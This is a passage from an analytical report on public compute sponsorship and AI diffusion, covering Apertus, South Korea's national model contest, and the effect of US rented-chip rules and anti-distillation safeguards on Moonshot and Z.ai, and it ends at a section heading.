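In late 2022 Cottier estimated a 10 per cent chance that a Western government body would, by late 2027, spend at least $10 million on a language model built by academics. Within three years, Apertus and Ai2's award had each met most of those conditions.

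| Condition | Apertus | Ai2's award |
|---|---|---|
| Western state support | Yes | Yes |
| Academic group | Yes | Partly: a nonprofit with university partners |
| Funding of $10 million or more | Computing time probably worth that much | Yes, $75 million from NSF |
| To train a language model | Yes | Partly: also a shared cluster and other kinds of model |

Whether Apertus had more than $10 million in funding depends on whether computing time counts. The Apertus paper acknowledges a grant from CSCS but doesn't give the amount. *Buy versus Build an LLM* assumes a price of $2 an hour for similar chips, which would make Apertus's 6 million GPU hours worth $12 million. They would be worth more than $10 million at any price above $1.67 an hour.

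Cottier's usage suggests computing time should count as funding. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, he lists access to another party's hardware as a form of compute sponsorship, alongside gifts of hardware and money for compute. He also based his forecast partly on BLOOM, whose French grant of supercomputer time he described as about $3 million in funding. By that standard, Apertus fulfilled the forecast.

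If only cash counts, Ai2's award is the only one that might qualify. Thirteen per cent of NSF's share would reach the threshold, but the announcements do not show how much will go to language models or to the university partners. If "academic" means only universities, the award may fall short.

Cottier had only one example to go on, and with two such close matches in under three years, his estimate of 10 per cent looks too low. A single outcome would not be enough to show that it was wrong, since one in ten such forecasts should come true.

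He also expected that, for the most advanced AI, sponsorship would matter less than the spread of knowledge among companies that could pay for their own compute, because sponsored groups start with fewer resources. Apertus's results are consistent with his expectation.

### Experiments, data, staff and a moving target

A well-supported academic group can now afford a training run of GPT-3's size. Paying for the experiments that make a larger run worthwhile is harder. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work takes up 82 per cent of the effort in some training projects, which would make total compute 5.6 times that of the final run. If the same share applied to Olmo 3.1, the whole project would have cost about $16.5 million instead of $3 million. Ai2 used the estimate to argue that openness saves other labs from repeating its experiments, and it may have picked unusually exploratory projects.

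A factor of 5.6 is more than Cottier's cost model allows even for an inexperienced team. Ai2 had already trained several generations of models, so inexperience cannot explain its high figure. Cottier was estimating the cost of reproducing GPT-3, whose settings OpenAI had already published, whereas Ai2 was also trying out new methods.

The Swiss team had too little time for experiments at full size. In a small trial, its methods let a 7-billion-parameter model match the loss of Ai2's OLMo 2 on the same text with 30 per cent fewer tokens, though the trial covered only the first 80 billion tokens. At full size, Apertus 70B improved less than expected when the team lowered the learning rate at the end of training, which usually produces a clear gain. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspected that the rate had been too low from the start, and said the project's "tight schedule" had kept them from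 testing more values at scale. The 70-billion-parameter model also had an unusually small lead over the 8-billion-parameter one, which is consistent with poor settings.

Reinforcement learning also depends on experiments. The extra 21 days of training for Olmo 3.1 would have cost only about $226,000 at $2 a chip-hour. But the *Olmo 3* report explains that developers have less theory to guide this kind of training, so they have to run several experiments to find good settings for each new base model. The first Olmo 3 run took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to instability.

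Having to use legally clean data is also a constraint, but its effect is harder to measure. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. The Swiss team checked these files in January 2025 and removed text from any site that had opted out, including text collected years earlier. This removed about 8 per cent of the English data and 4 per cent of the rest. The team also avoided code and post-training data with restrictive licences.

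In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built one of its models on Apertus, said that a truly open model cannot use some data and that this affects performance. The excluded pages may well be better than average, but with 15 trillion tokens left, a loss of 8 per cent is unlikely to explain most of an 18-point gap on MMLU. OLMo 2, whose training data is also public, scored higher on that test with fewer than half as many parameters.

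Ai2's most serious recent problem was keeping its staff. The NSF award promised five years of funding for compute and research, but Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, later left for Microsoft. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team*, at least ten people made the same move, including the core of the OLMo team.

Money may also have played a part in the departures. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* links them to a change at Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual grant with support for individual proposals, and they expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund's spokesperson said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still working out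 its strategy. Ai2 told GeekWire that its 2026 programmes were fully funded and that the NSF project was unaffected. It has also rehired Iz Beltagy, a member of the original OLMo team, to lead research on the models.

How much these shortages matter depends on what the models are for. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, said in a statement from CSCS (2026) that the project was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino, for example, has chosen Apertus to translate sensitive documents on its own machines. But Liip, a Zurich software agency, told Swissinfo that it had not thought Apertus ready for client projects.

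Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models had to be competitive and not just copies of models from 6 to 12 months earlier. When he left Ai2, he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that its models had been influential despite "obviously being far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of the same size.

The level needed to meet Lambert's standard keeps rising. More than a year before Apertus came out, Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with about six times as much compute as Apertus used. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

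The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. It continued training the existing 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens, including images and audio, according to the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The update took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly three times GPT-3's training compute. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs its user community, acknowledged to Swissinfo that not everyone agrees with how those resources are divided.

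## South Korea's contest for a national model: what state-supplied chips can buy

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 to produce a Korean model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The state lent chips to several teams at once and planned to drop the weakest about every six months. Switzerland gave its public computing time to one team, and earlier sponsors, such as the French state with BLOOM, had also each backed a single project. The Korean teams faced the same tests at the same time with roughly known support, so the contest is the closest thing so far to a trial of compute sponsorship.

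### What the teams received

Fifteen consortia applied, and the ministry chose five in August 2025. They were led by Naver Cloud, part of the company that had built HyperClova in 2021; the telephone company SK Telecom; LG AI Research; NC AI; and Upstage, a start-up. The ministry turned down two well-known technology companies, Kakao and KT. The Korea Times, in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, reported support of 200 billion won, about $150 million. A year later, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, put the whole budget at about $350 million. The smaller figure may cover only the early rounds.

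For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. An equal split would have given each about as many chips as Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. From 2026 the state supplied B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) gives the numbers.

| Team | Late 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
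|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Share of the 3,000 | About 768 B200s | About 1,000 B200s |
| Upstage | Share of the 3,000 | About 768 B200s | About 1,000 B200s |
| SK Telecom | Its own chips | About 768 B200s | About 1,000 B200s |
| NC AI | Share of the 3,000 | Out | Out |
| Naver Cloud | Its own chips | Out | Out |
| Motif Technologies | Not yet in the contest | About 768 B200s | Out |

The government also spent about $45 million on data in the first round. Most of it went to Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use, and each team got about $2 million to buy data of its own.

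The remaining offer was about $1.4 million per team to recruit researchers from abroad. Only Upstage took it. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on Upstage's first entry, acknowledges all three kinds of help. The other teams may have had enough researchers, which would count against expertise as a bottleneck. But the offer may also have been too small to be worth the trouble, since $1.4 million would not hire many researchers whom American labs also wanted.

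### January: why Naver went out

LG won the first round with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, and came first in all three parts: benchmarks, expert review and user tests. NC AI finished last. LG and NC AI had both borrowed chips from the state, so the chips alone did not determine how well a team did.

The original plan was to drop one team, but the ministry also disqualified Naver. Naver's language model relied on encoders, separate networks that turn images and sound into a form the model can process, and the company had taken these already trained from Alibaba's Qwen models. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, the ministry let teams use open-source tools but required them to train every part of the model from newly initialised weights. Naver accepted the decision and did not try to re-enter. Kan and colleagues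 are more sympathetic to Naver, because the ministry was vague about the rules until after the teams had submitted their models.

Outside the contest, reusing a free encoder would have been a sensible way to save compute, so Naver's exit doesn't show whether it lacked chips or skill. Because the rule forbids this shortcut, the contest's results also slightly understate what other developers, who can take it, could achieve with the same number of chips.

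The ministry held a second selection to fill the empty place and chose Motif Technologies, which had fewer than 30 staff. Motif had split off from Moreh, a Korean AI infrastructure software company, in February 2025. Its first model, released that June, had only 2.6 billion parameters. Motif joined the contest in February 2026, with less time to prepare than its rivals, as The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) points out.

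### August: first on the index, out of the contest

The four remaining teams released new models in July. On 13 August, the testing company Artificial Analysis published their scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and other work. Motif's Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's Solar Open 2 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 31, according to 서 (2026), in *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위*. The ministry eliminated Motif on 18 August, even though its model had the highest score of the four.

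The index was worth only 25 of the 100 points. The other 75 came from a Korean public benchmark (15 points), a panel of ten experts (35), 49 heads of AI start-ups (15) and 185 members of the public (10). The ministry published the top score and the average for each part, which are listed in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026).

| Part | Points available | Top score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
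| Intelligence Index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 |
| Korean public benchmark | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 |
| Expert review | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 |
| Start-up heads | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 |
| General public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 |

Motif filed an objection asking for the detailed scores but not for its place back, and complained that the scoring formula had cut its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The formula looks fair enough. The index runs to 100 and counted for 25 points, so a 16-point lead is worth 16 × 0.25 = 4. Motif's real problem was the low weight given to the index.

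Kan and colleagues say that Motif came last in both the expert review and the user tests, that the users knew which company had made each model, and that vague criteria such as "ecosystem impact" favoured large companies. The ministry did not publish Motif's marks for the expert review or the user tests. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said the margin was narrow and Motif had done somewhat worse on usability. Some people in the industry suspected one team of tuning its model to the index. When the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the company found no evidence of systematic memorising, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026).

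The experts liked that SK Telecom's model already ran in large commercial services and that Upstage had connected its model to Daum, a web portal. A research company with fewer than 30 people could hardly have matched that in five months, whatever chips it had. The contest was partly about customers and partners, so a team's rank is a poor measure of how well it had trained its model.

### How far behind the leading labs

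The index is a better measure. The first three scores below come from the ministry's comparison in Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*.

| Model | Developer | Index score | Share of top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Anthropic | 63 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 62 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 61 | 97% |
| Motif 3 | Motif | 47 | 75% |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 | 59% |
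| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG | 31 | 49% |

The ministry calculated that a Korean model needed more than 57 points to meet the 95 per cent goal. All four fell short by at least ten points. Ryu said the gap to the best models had narrowed since the first round, but this is hard to check because the January round used a different set of benchmarks.

Motif did much better against other open-weight models. It beat the best American ones (Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra) and trailed only Chinese ones. Upstage had a narrower success, on Korean-language tests. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Solar Open 2 the highest average on these tests of all the models compared, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and small closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

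The largest models did worst. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion parameters and Motif 3 has 314 billion, while SK Telecom's model had grown from 519 billion in its first entry to 688 billion. LG had also made its model much bigger. Lim Woo-hyung, one of the heads of LG AI Research, called the increase a strategic choice that LG had to make to compete with the leading labs, and admitted that progress might look slow for now (quoted in 안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). LG may be right in the long run, but a contest with a test every six months is poorly suited to a strategy that takes longer to show results.

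### What Motif did with 768 chips

Motif published enough about its model to work out the training compute. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report, describes a sparse design that uses 13.2 billion parameters on each token and learned from about 12.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 13.2 billion × 12.5 trillion ≈ 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about three times GPT-3's training compute and less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's. The training would take 30 days on 768 B200s if each chip performed 500 trillion operations a second, about half the speed that NVIDIA's engineers reached on the newer GB300. That would have left Motif roughly four of its five months for experiments and post-training.

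Kan and colleagues estimated that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. The ministry expected to pay about 40 billion won to rent 1,000 B200s for six months. At that rate, 768 chips for five months would cost a similar sum, about $19 million.

Before post-training, Motif 3 answered 86.2 per cent of the questions in MMLU correctly. Apertus 70B had scored 65.2 per cent with more than six times the training compute. The tests may have differed in detail, and Motif could draw on almost another year of other people's published work.

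Motif 3 relied heavily on work that others had released. About 70 per cent of its pretraining text came from Nemotron, a collection of datasets that NVIDIA gives away. Its training software was based on TorchTitan, and its reinforcement learning used a free NVIDIA library. It also used DeepSeek's compressed attention memory, its adjustable bonus that spreads tokens among experts, and its code for fast multiplication of one-byte numbers. Motif 3 is a clear case of what Cottier called a diffusion cascade. It also shows how little the "from scratch" rule covered. The ministry gave Motif high marks for technical independence because the company had designed its own architecture and tokenizer, although most of the model's pretraining text came from NVIDIA, an American company.

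Motif still had to do difficult work of its own. In trials on models with about 10 billion parameters, its version of DeepSeek's attention method reached the same loss with 9.2 per cent fewer tokens. It also packed common phrases such as "of the" into single tokens, so its 12.5 trillion tokens held as much text as more than 15 trillion of other developers' tokens, which saves about a sixth of the compute. During training, the software that assigns tokens to experts sometimes broke down in the early layers, and some experts got far too few tokens. The engineers repaired a broken layer by copying the settings from a healthy one next to it, which a team that had only downloaded the tools would not have known to do.

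### Skill against length of support

LG and Upstage had about 11 months of state-supplied chips before the August round, while Motif had about five. In early 2026 all three had the same number of B200s. Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage is therefore hard to attribute to the state's chips, and skill is the most likely explanation.

But when Motif started in February, it had already published its attention design and a method for running its optimiser across many chips. Starting late may have helped, because Motif could plan its model around newer datasets while its rivals were tied to earlier models and promises. Its result is also only one team's score on one index. On the Korean public benchmark, the best team was only 0.35 points above the average.

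Motif's result doesn't show that skill can replace chips either. The company had raised just $17 million, so a $15 million computing bill would have used up nearly all of it. Kan and colleagues say that it had access to 768 B200s, the same number the state lent each team, so it probably had no other large cluster. Much like EleutherAI when it used CoreWeave's chips, Motif had engineers who could make good use of a cluster but no way to pay for one, so getting a loan of chips mattered more than how long the loan lasted.

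The contest cannot show how much the chips helped the other teams. The ministry had picked them because they were already capable, and SK Telecom, LG and Naver had all trained language models before ChatGPT came out. A fair test would need similar teams that got no chips. Kakao and KT come closest, but the ministry had chosen other bids over theirs, and both are large companies with their own money. In 2026 the remaining teams also got the same number of chips, which makes their skill easier to compare but makes it impossible to see what a larger or smaller loan would have done.

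### From several teams to one

By August the ministry doubted that it should keep dividing its chips. Ryu said there was a consensus on changing how it supported the teams so that they could match the leading labs, and the ministry was considering putting its resources into a single large model.

In October the government announced a separate project, due to start in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, about ten times the estimated budget of the whole contest. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. This comes to about $290,000 per chip, so the sum presumably covers much more than the chips. Participating companies must match the state's investment.

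Ryu said the choice had been between giving competing companies more chips and having them "pool all available resources". The companies in the contest told the ministry that they would need to pool resources to compete with the leading labs. These companies know the work best, but they also stand to receive the money.

The other 800 billion won is for training data, about a fifth of the budget for chips. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's raw dataset cost about a thirtieth as much as the compute for a typical project. The comparison is rough because it sets a planned budget against an estimated cost, but Korea evidently does not expect to match the leading labs with free web text.

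The original contest continues. Nam reported that the ministry would choose two finalists by the end of 2026, but the date has since moved to February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Each finalist will get 1,000 chips for the rest of 2027 and can either join the new project or adapt its model for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubted that the country needed both programmes, since companies and public bodies would probably use whichever model was better. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to say first what the new project should achieve and how long it should take. Choi said the original contest had also set out to match the best models of its day, but the leading models had since improved.

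## Moonshot and Z.ai in 2026: capable teams losing access to chips and to rivals' outputs

In November 2026, two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, were about to lose access to some of their chips because a new American rule threatened the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic had also made it harder to train other models on their models' answers. Moonshot and Z.ai kept their engineers, software and public attention, so their later progress is a fairly direct test of how much chips and rivals' outputs matter.

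Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had provided the chips for GLM-130B in 2022. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.

### Kimi K3 and the July shortage

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its parameters ten days later. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the model had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, two of the top American models, on some benchmarks, including a ranking for front-end code (code for the part of a website that visitors see).

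K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), it sends each token to 16 of 896 experts and so uses only 104 billion parameters at a time. If Moonshot trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, the formula for training compute gives

6 × 104 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

or about six times DeepSeek-V3's total. The token count is an assumption, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

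On 19 July, three days after the announcement, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It said that demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached the limit of its GPU capacity. Existing subscribers kept access, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. Shen noted that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

The pause shows that Moonshot was short of chips for serving users, but not that it had too few to train K3, which it had just finished. Publicity, which Cottier counted as an accelerating factor, had brought in customers faster than the company could find chips to serve them.

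### How users compete with the next model

Serving and training often use the same chips. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, while using a model takes two, so three tokens of use take about as much computation as one token of training. Training a model of K3's size on 33 trillion tokens in 90 days requires processing about 370 billion tokens a day. Serving customers 1.1 trillion tokens a day would take about as much computation each day as that training run.

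The real burden is probably heavier, because chips generating an answer one token at a time sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. K3 also needs 2.8 terabytes of memory for its weights alone, at one byte per parameter, which fills 35 chips of 80 gigabytes each.

Moonshot had already designed K3 to save memory on long texts. Of its 93 layers, 69 keep a fixed-size summary instead of a record that grows with every token. The other 24 keep a growing record, using a version of the compressed attention memory that DeepSeek developed. Moonshot still ran short of compute, even though it evidently had the skill to economise.

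A company in this position can turn customers away, as Moonshot did, or limit what they can do, as DeepSeek did in November. Either choice protects the chips set aside for training but gives up income that could have paid for more chips. Publishing the parameters eases the problem somewhat, since other companies can then run K3 on their own hardware, but those companies earn much of the money.

On 17 November, Caixin reported that Chinese labs were updating their models more slowly and looking for growth in office applications and other software built around the models. The American rule took effect two days later, so it cannot have caused the slowdown by itself.

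### The American rule on rented chips

For years, a Chinese company that could not import NVIDIA's best chips could legally rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. BIS decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014.

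The news site The Information reported that NVIDIA chips outside China had been decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains how it works. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China.

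The rule therefore controls the supply of chips to the data centre, and the rental contract determines whether the supplier needs a licence. The rule also applies when a data centre that already has its chips starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. Cornelißen gives the same figure, or 330 of the newer B200s.

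The limit appears to cover all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so a single lab might get less. Data centres that share work over a network as one system count as a single site. A developer therefore can't get round the limit by spreading a training run over several small sites, because the chips in a run have to exchange data constantly.

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one risk restrictions on their future chip supply.

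The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, except companies based in the United States. Some Chinese computing had already moved to this region. According to The New York Times, the company Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report on Moonshot and Z.ai, links to coverage of the data centre.

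### What 750 chips can train

The limit is ample for a university but restrictive for a company that wants to compete with the leading labs. Chips rented up to the limit have a combined peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The table below assumes that a developer reaches 35 per cent of that speed, as DeepSeek did with V3, and runs the chips without interruption.

| Final training run | Training compute | Time at the limit |
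|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 weeks |
| Motif 3 | 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 14 months |
| A model of K3's size, with 33 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 years |

Finishing the last of these runs in three months would take about 7,600 H100s, roughly ten times the limit. A lab under the limit could still use rented chips for trial runs and post-training, but it would have to pretrain its largest models elsewhere.

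Moonshot has been trying to rent more in Europe, but this does not avoid the limit, which applies worldwide. Developers could also import chips directly. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications to export some chips to China, such as NVIDIA's H200, case by case. A developer that depends on such licences cannot plan a training run until it has them.

### What a rival's answers are worth

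Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, saves compute mainly in post-training. In the reinforcement learning used to train models such as R1, most attempts at a hard problem may fail. With distillation, a model can learn from one good answer produced with another developer's compute.

Training on a stronger model's outputs also reduces the expertise a lab needs. The stronger model's developer has already worked out which problems to train on, how to score the answers and which settings keep training stable, and the lab gets some of the benefit without repeating the experiments. Good examples are also expensive to make by hand, as DeepSeek reportedly found.

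Distillation cannot replace pretraining, though. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, says that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. Even at 10,000 tokens each, these exchanges would total 230 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. A company that copied them all would still need thousands of chips to build the model that learned from them.

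OpenAI has also accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, which is more useful to a copier than the final answer because it shows each step of the solution. Both accusations come from competitors, who have an interest in attributing a rival's success to copying. But a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, which is consistent with the accusations.

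Access to a rival's model is therefore an input that the rival can take away, unlike the public web text that made data a minor bottleneck in Cottier's study. But safeguards at two labs are less effective when other labs offer models that are nearly as good. According to Reuters, Moonshot has begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead, which it found attractive after their latest releases.

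### The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had planned to release it that month. One of them said better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. Z.ai now hoped to finish training by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

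The safeguards explain the missed November date better than the rule does. The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, and data centres already serving Chinese customers had until February to get a licence. Z.ai should therefore also have been able to finish by the end of the year on any chips it was already renting. If the rule does delay GLM-5.5, Z.ai was probably counting on extra capacity, or data centres may be dropping Chinese customers before the deadline.

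There are signs that Chinese customers are leaving Asian data centres. The Business Times links to a report that the data centres were approaching American clients to replace demand from China. The price of renting NVIDIA's B300 chip had also fallen by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. Rental prices change for many reasons, but losing large customers would tend to lower them.

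Moonshot has not missed an announced date. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would then arrive around mid-2027 or later instead of in January 2027.

This forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot depends on rented chips. If K4 needs a fixed amount of compute, and computing takes up the whole six months, doubling the time to twelve months would mean Moonshot had lost half its compute. If two of the six months go on other work, the remaining four would stretch to ten, and the loss would be 60 per cent. Moonshot could avoid some of the delay by training a smaller model.

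### Smaller models and Chinese chips

Z.ai brought out GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company started from a 750-billion-parameter model it already had and changed the design, which it says makes GLM-5.4 as capable as models three or four times that size. If so, Z.ai can make up for some of the compute it lacks with better engineering, as DeepSeek did with V3.

The claim is Z.ai's own, and parameter counts are a poor guide to how much compute it saved. A model can compensate for fewer parameters by passing each token through the same layers several times, which saves memory but not computation. Z.ai still wants to build a 3-trillion-parameter model, so it evidently does not think GLM-5.4 has made size unnecessary.

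Moonshot has also kept improving K3. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (孙, 2026) describes an October version that is better at coding, financial research and 3D design, and that Moonshot deliberately made less capable of cyberattacks. Updates like this and GLM-5.4 start from an existing model, so they usually need far less compute than a new flagship. A chip shortage could therefore delay K4 and GLM-5.5 for months while customers still get regular improvements.

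Chinese chips may fill part of the gap. Constantin reports that Z.ai has switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Moonshot, which trains its models on rented chips abroad, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Even if Chinese chips remain hard to use for pretraining, as DeepSeek's experience suggests, a company could serve its customers on them and use its NVIDIA chips to train the next model.

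### Telling the two causes apart

The evidence on these delays is weaker than for the older cases. Reuters relied on unnamed people, who mostly described what they expect to happen. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. People close to a late project may prefer to blame American policy for problems that began inside the company, and new models often miss their planned dates anyway.

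The effects of the rule are also hard to separate from those of the safeguards, because both arrived within a few months of each other and affect the same companies. A lab that can no longer train on a rival's outputs has to do more reinforcement learning of its own, which takes chips. Better safeguards therefore make a chip shortage worse, so adding up separate delays for each cause would be misleading.

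Both companies have had to cope with the safeguards, but Moonshot depends more on rented chips abroad, while Z.ai has begun to run its own data centre. If the rule is the main obstacle, Moonshot should slow down more than Z.ai after 17 February 2027. If the safeguards matter more, Z.ai's data centre should give it little advantage. This comparison will be imperfect, because Moonshot has already found other models to learn from, and the US government may grant licences to some of the data centres Moonshot uses.

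## What studies of many models show about compute and skill

In most of the earlier cases, including Moonshot and Z.ai, several inputs changed together, so we cannot tell from the outcomes how much each one mattered. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by comparing many models at once, but their results depend heavily on how they price chips, count compute and decide when one model has caught up with another.

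### What developers spend on chips and staff

Cottier ranked compute ahead of expertise partly because it cost much more. In 2022 he estimated that compute for the average GPT-3-like project cost 16 times as much as salaries (90% CI: 3–81 times). He also estimated that compute made up 87% of the two combined (90% CI: 64–98%). A ratio of 16 to 1 would make it 94%, but salaries look small under either estimate. The raw dataset cost even less, about 1/31 as much as compute.

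Two years later, he led a study at Epoch AI that attributed a much larger share of the cost to staff. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research and engineering staff accounted for 29–49 per cent of the total with equity (company shares given as pay) included, and 19–33 per cent without it.

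Equity explains part of the change. The 2024 team assumed base salaries of about $150,000 a year, but taxes, benefits and equity brought the median cost of an employee to $330,000. The choice of models also explains part of it. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because Google makes its own chips cheaply and partly because the Gemini paper lists 941 contributors. The later period explains less, since the staff share was nearly the same for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

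Most of the difference comes from the price of compute. In 2022 Cottier relied mainly on what a developer would pay to rent chips. The 2024 team counted only the value that chips lose while a project uses them:

hardware cost ≈ value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a year's use costs about 32 per cent of a chip's starting value. By this method, the hardware for GPT-3's whole development cost about $4 million, compared with Cottier's 2022 estimate of $49 million for compute, in which he had also allowed for more experiments.

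If hardware's $4 million was 47–64 per cent of GPT-3's total cost, as hardware's share was across the four models, staff cost roughly $2–4 million. At the 2022 price, compute would have cost 12 to 27 times as much as those staff, even with equity included, a range that contains the original estimate of 16.

The lower price is the relevant one for a company that owns its chips and will use them again. A newcomer has to rent chips or buy the whole cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, though the final training run used up only $40 million of hardware value and energy. By the same reasoning as for GPT-3, GPT-4's staff cost about $40–95 million, so a newcomer would have needed roughly 8 to 20 times as much money for chips as for people. The 2022 ratio is therefore closer to what an outsider faces.

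Neither study measures how hard it is to find the right people. EleutherAI depended on Sid Black but paid him no salary, and BLOOM depended on about three engineers whose pay would have been small compared with the French grant. Salaries show how scarce a skill is only if anyone willing to pay them can hire someone with that skill. Chip prices can also understate scarcity, as DeepSeek found when export rules stopped it from buying the chips it wanted.

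Compute bills have since grown sharply. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI gives no matching figure for staff, but they would have had to cost about $4 billion that quarter to make up even 29 per cent of the two combined. That is enough for 50,000 people at the 2024 study's median. Pay has probably risen, and the compute figure presumably includes chips that serve customers, but the staff share of Anthropic's spending is very likely below 29 per cent.

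### A regression on 809 models

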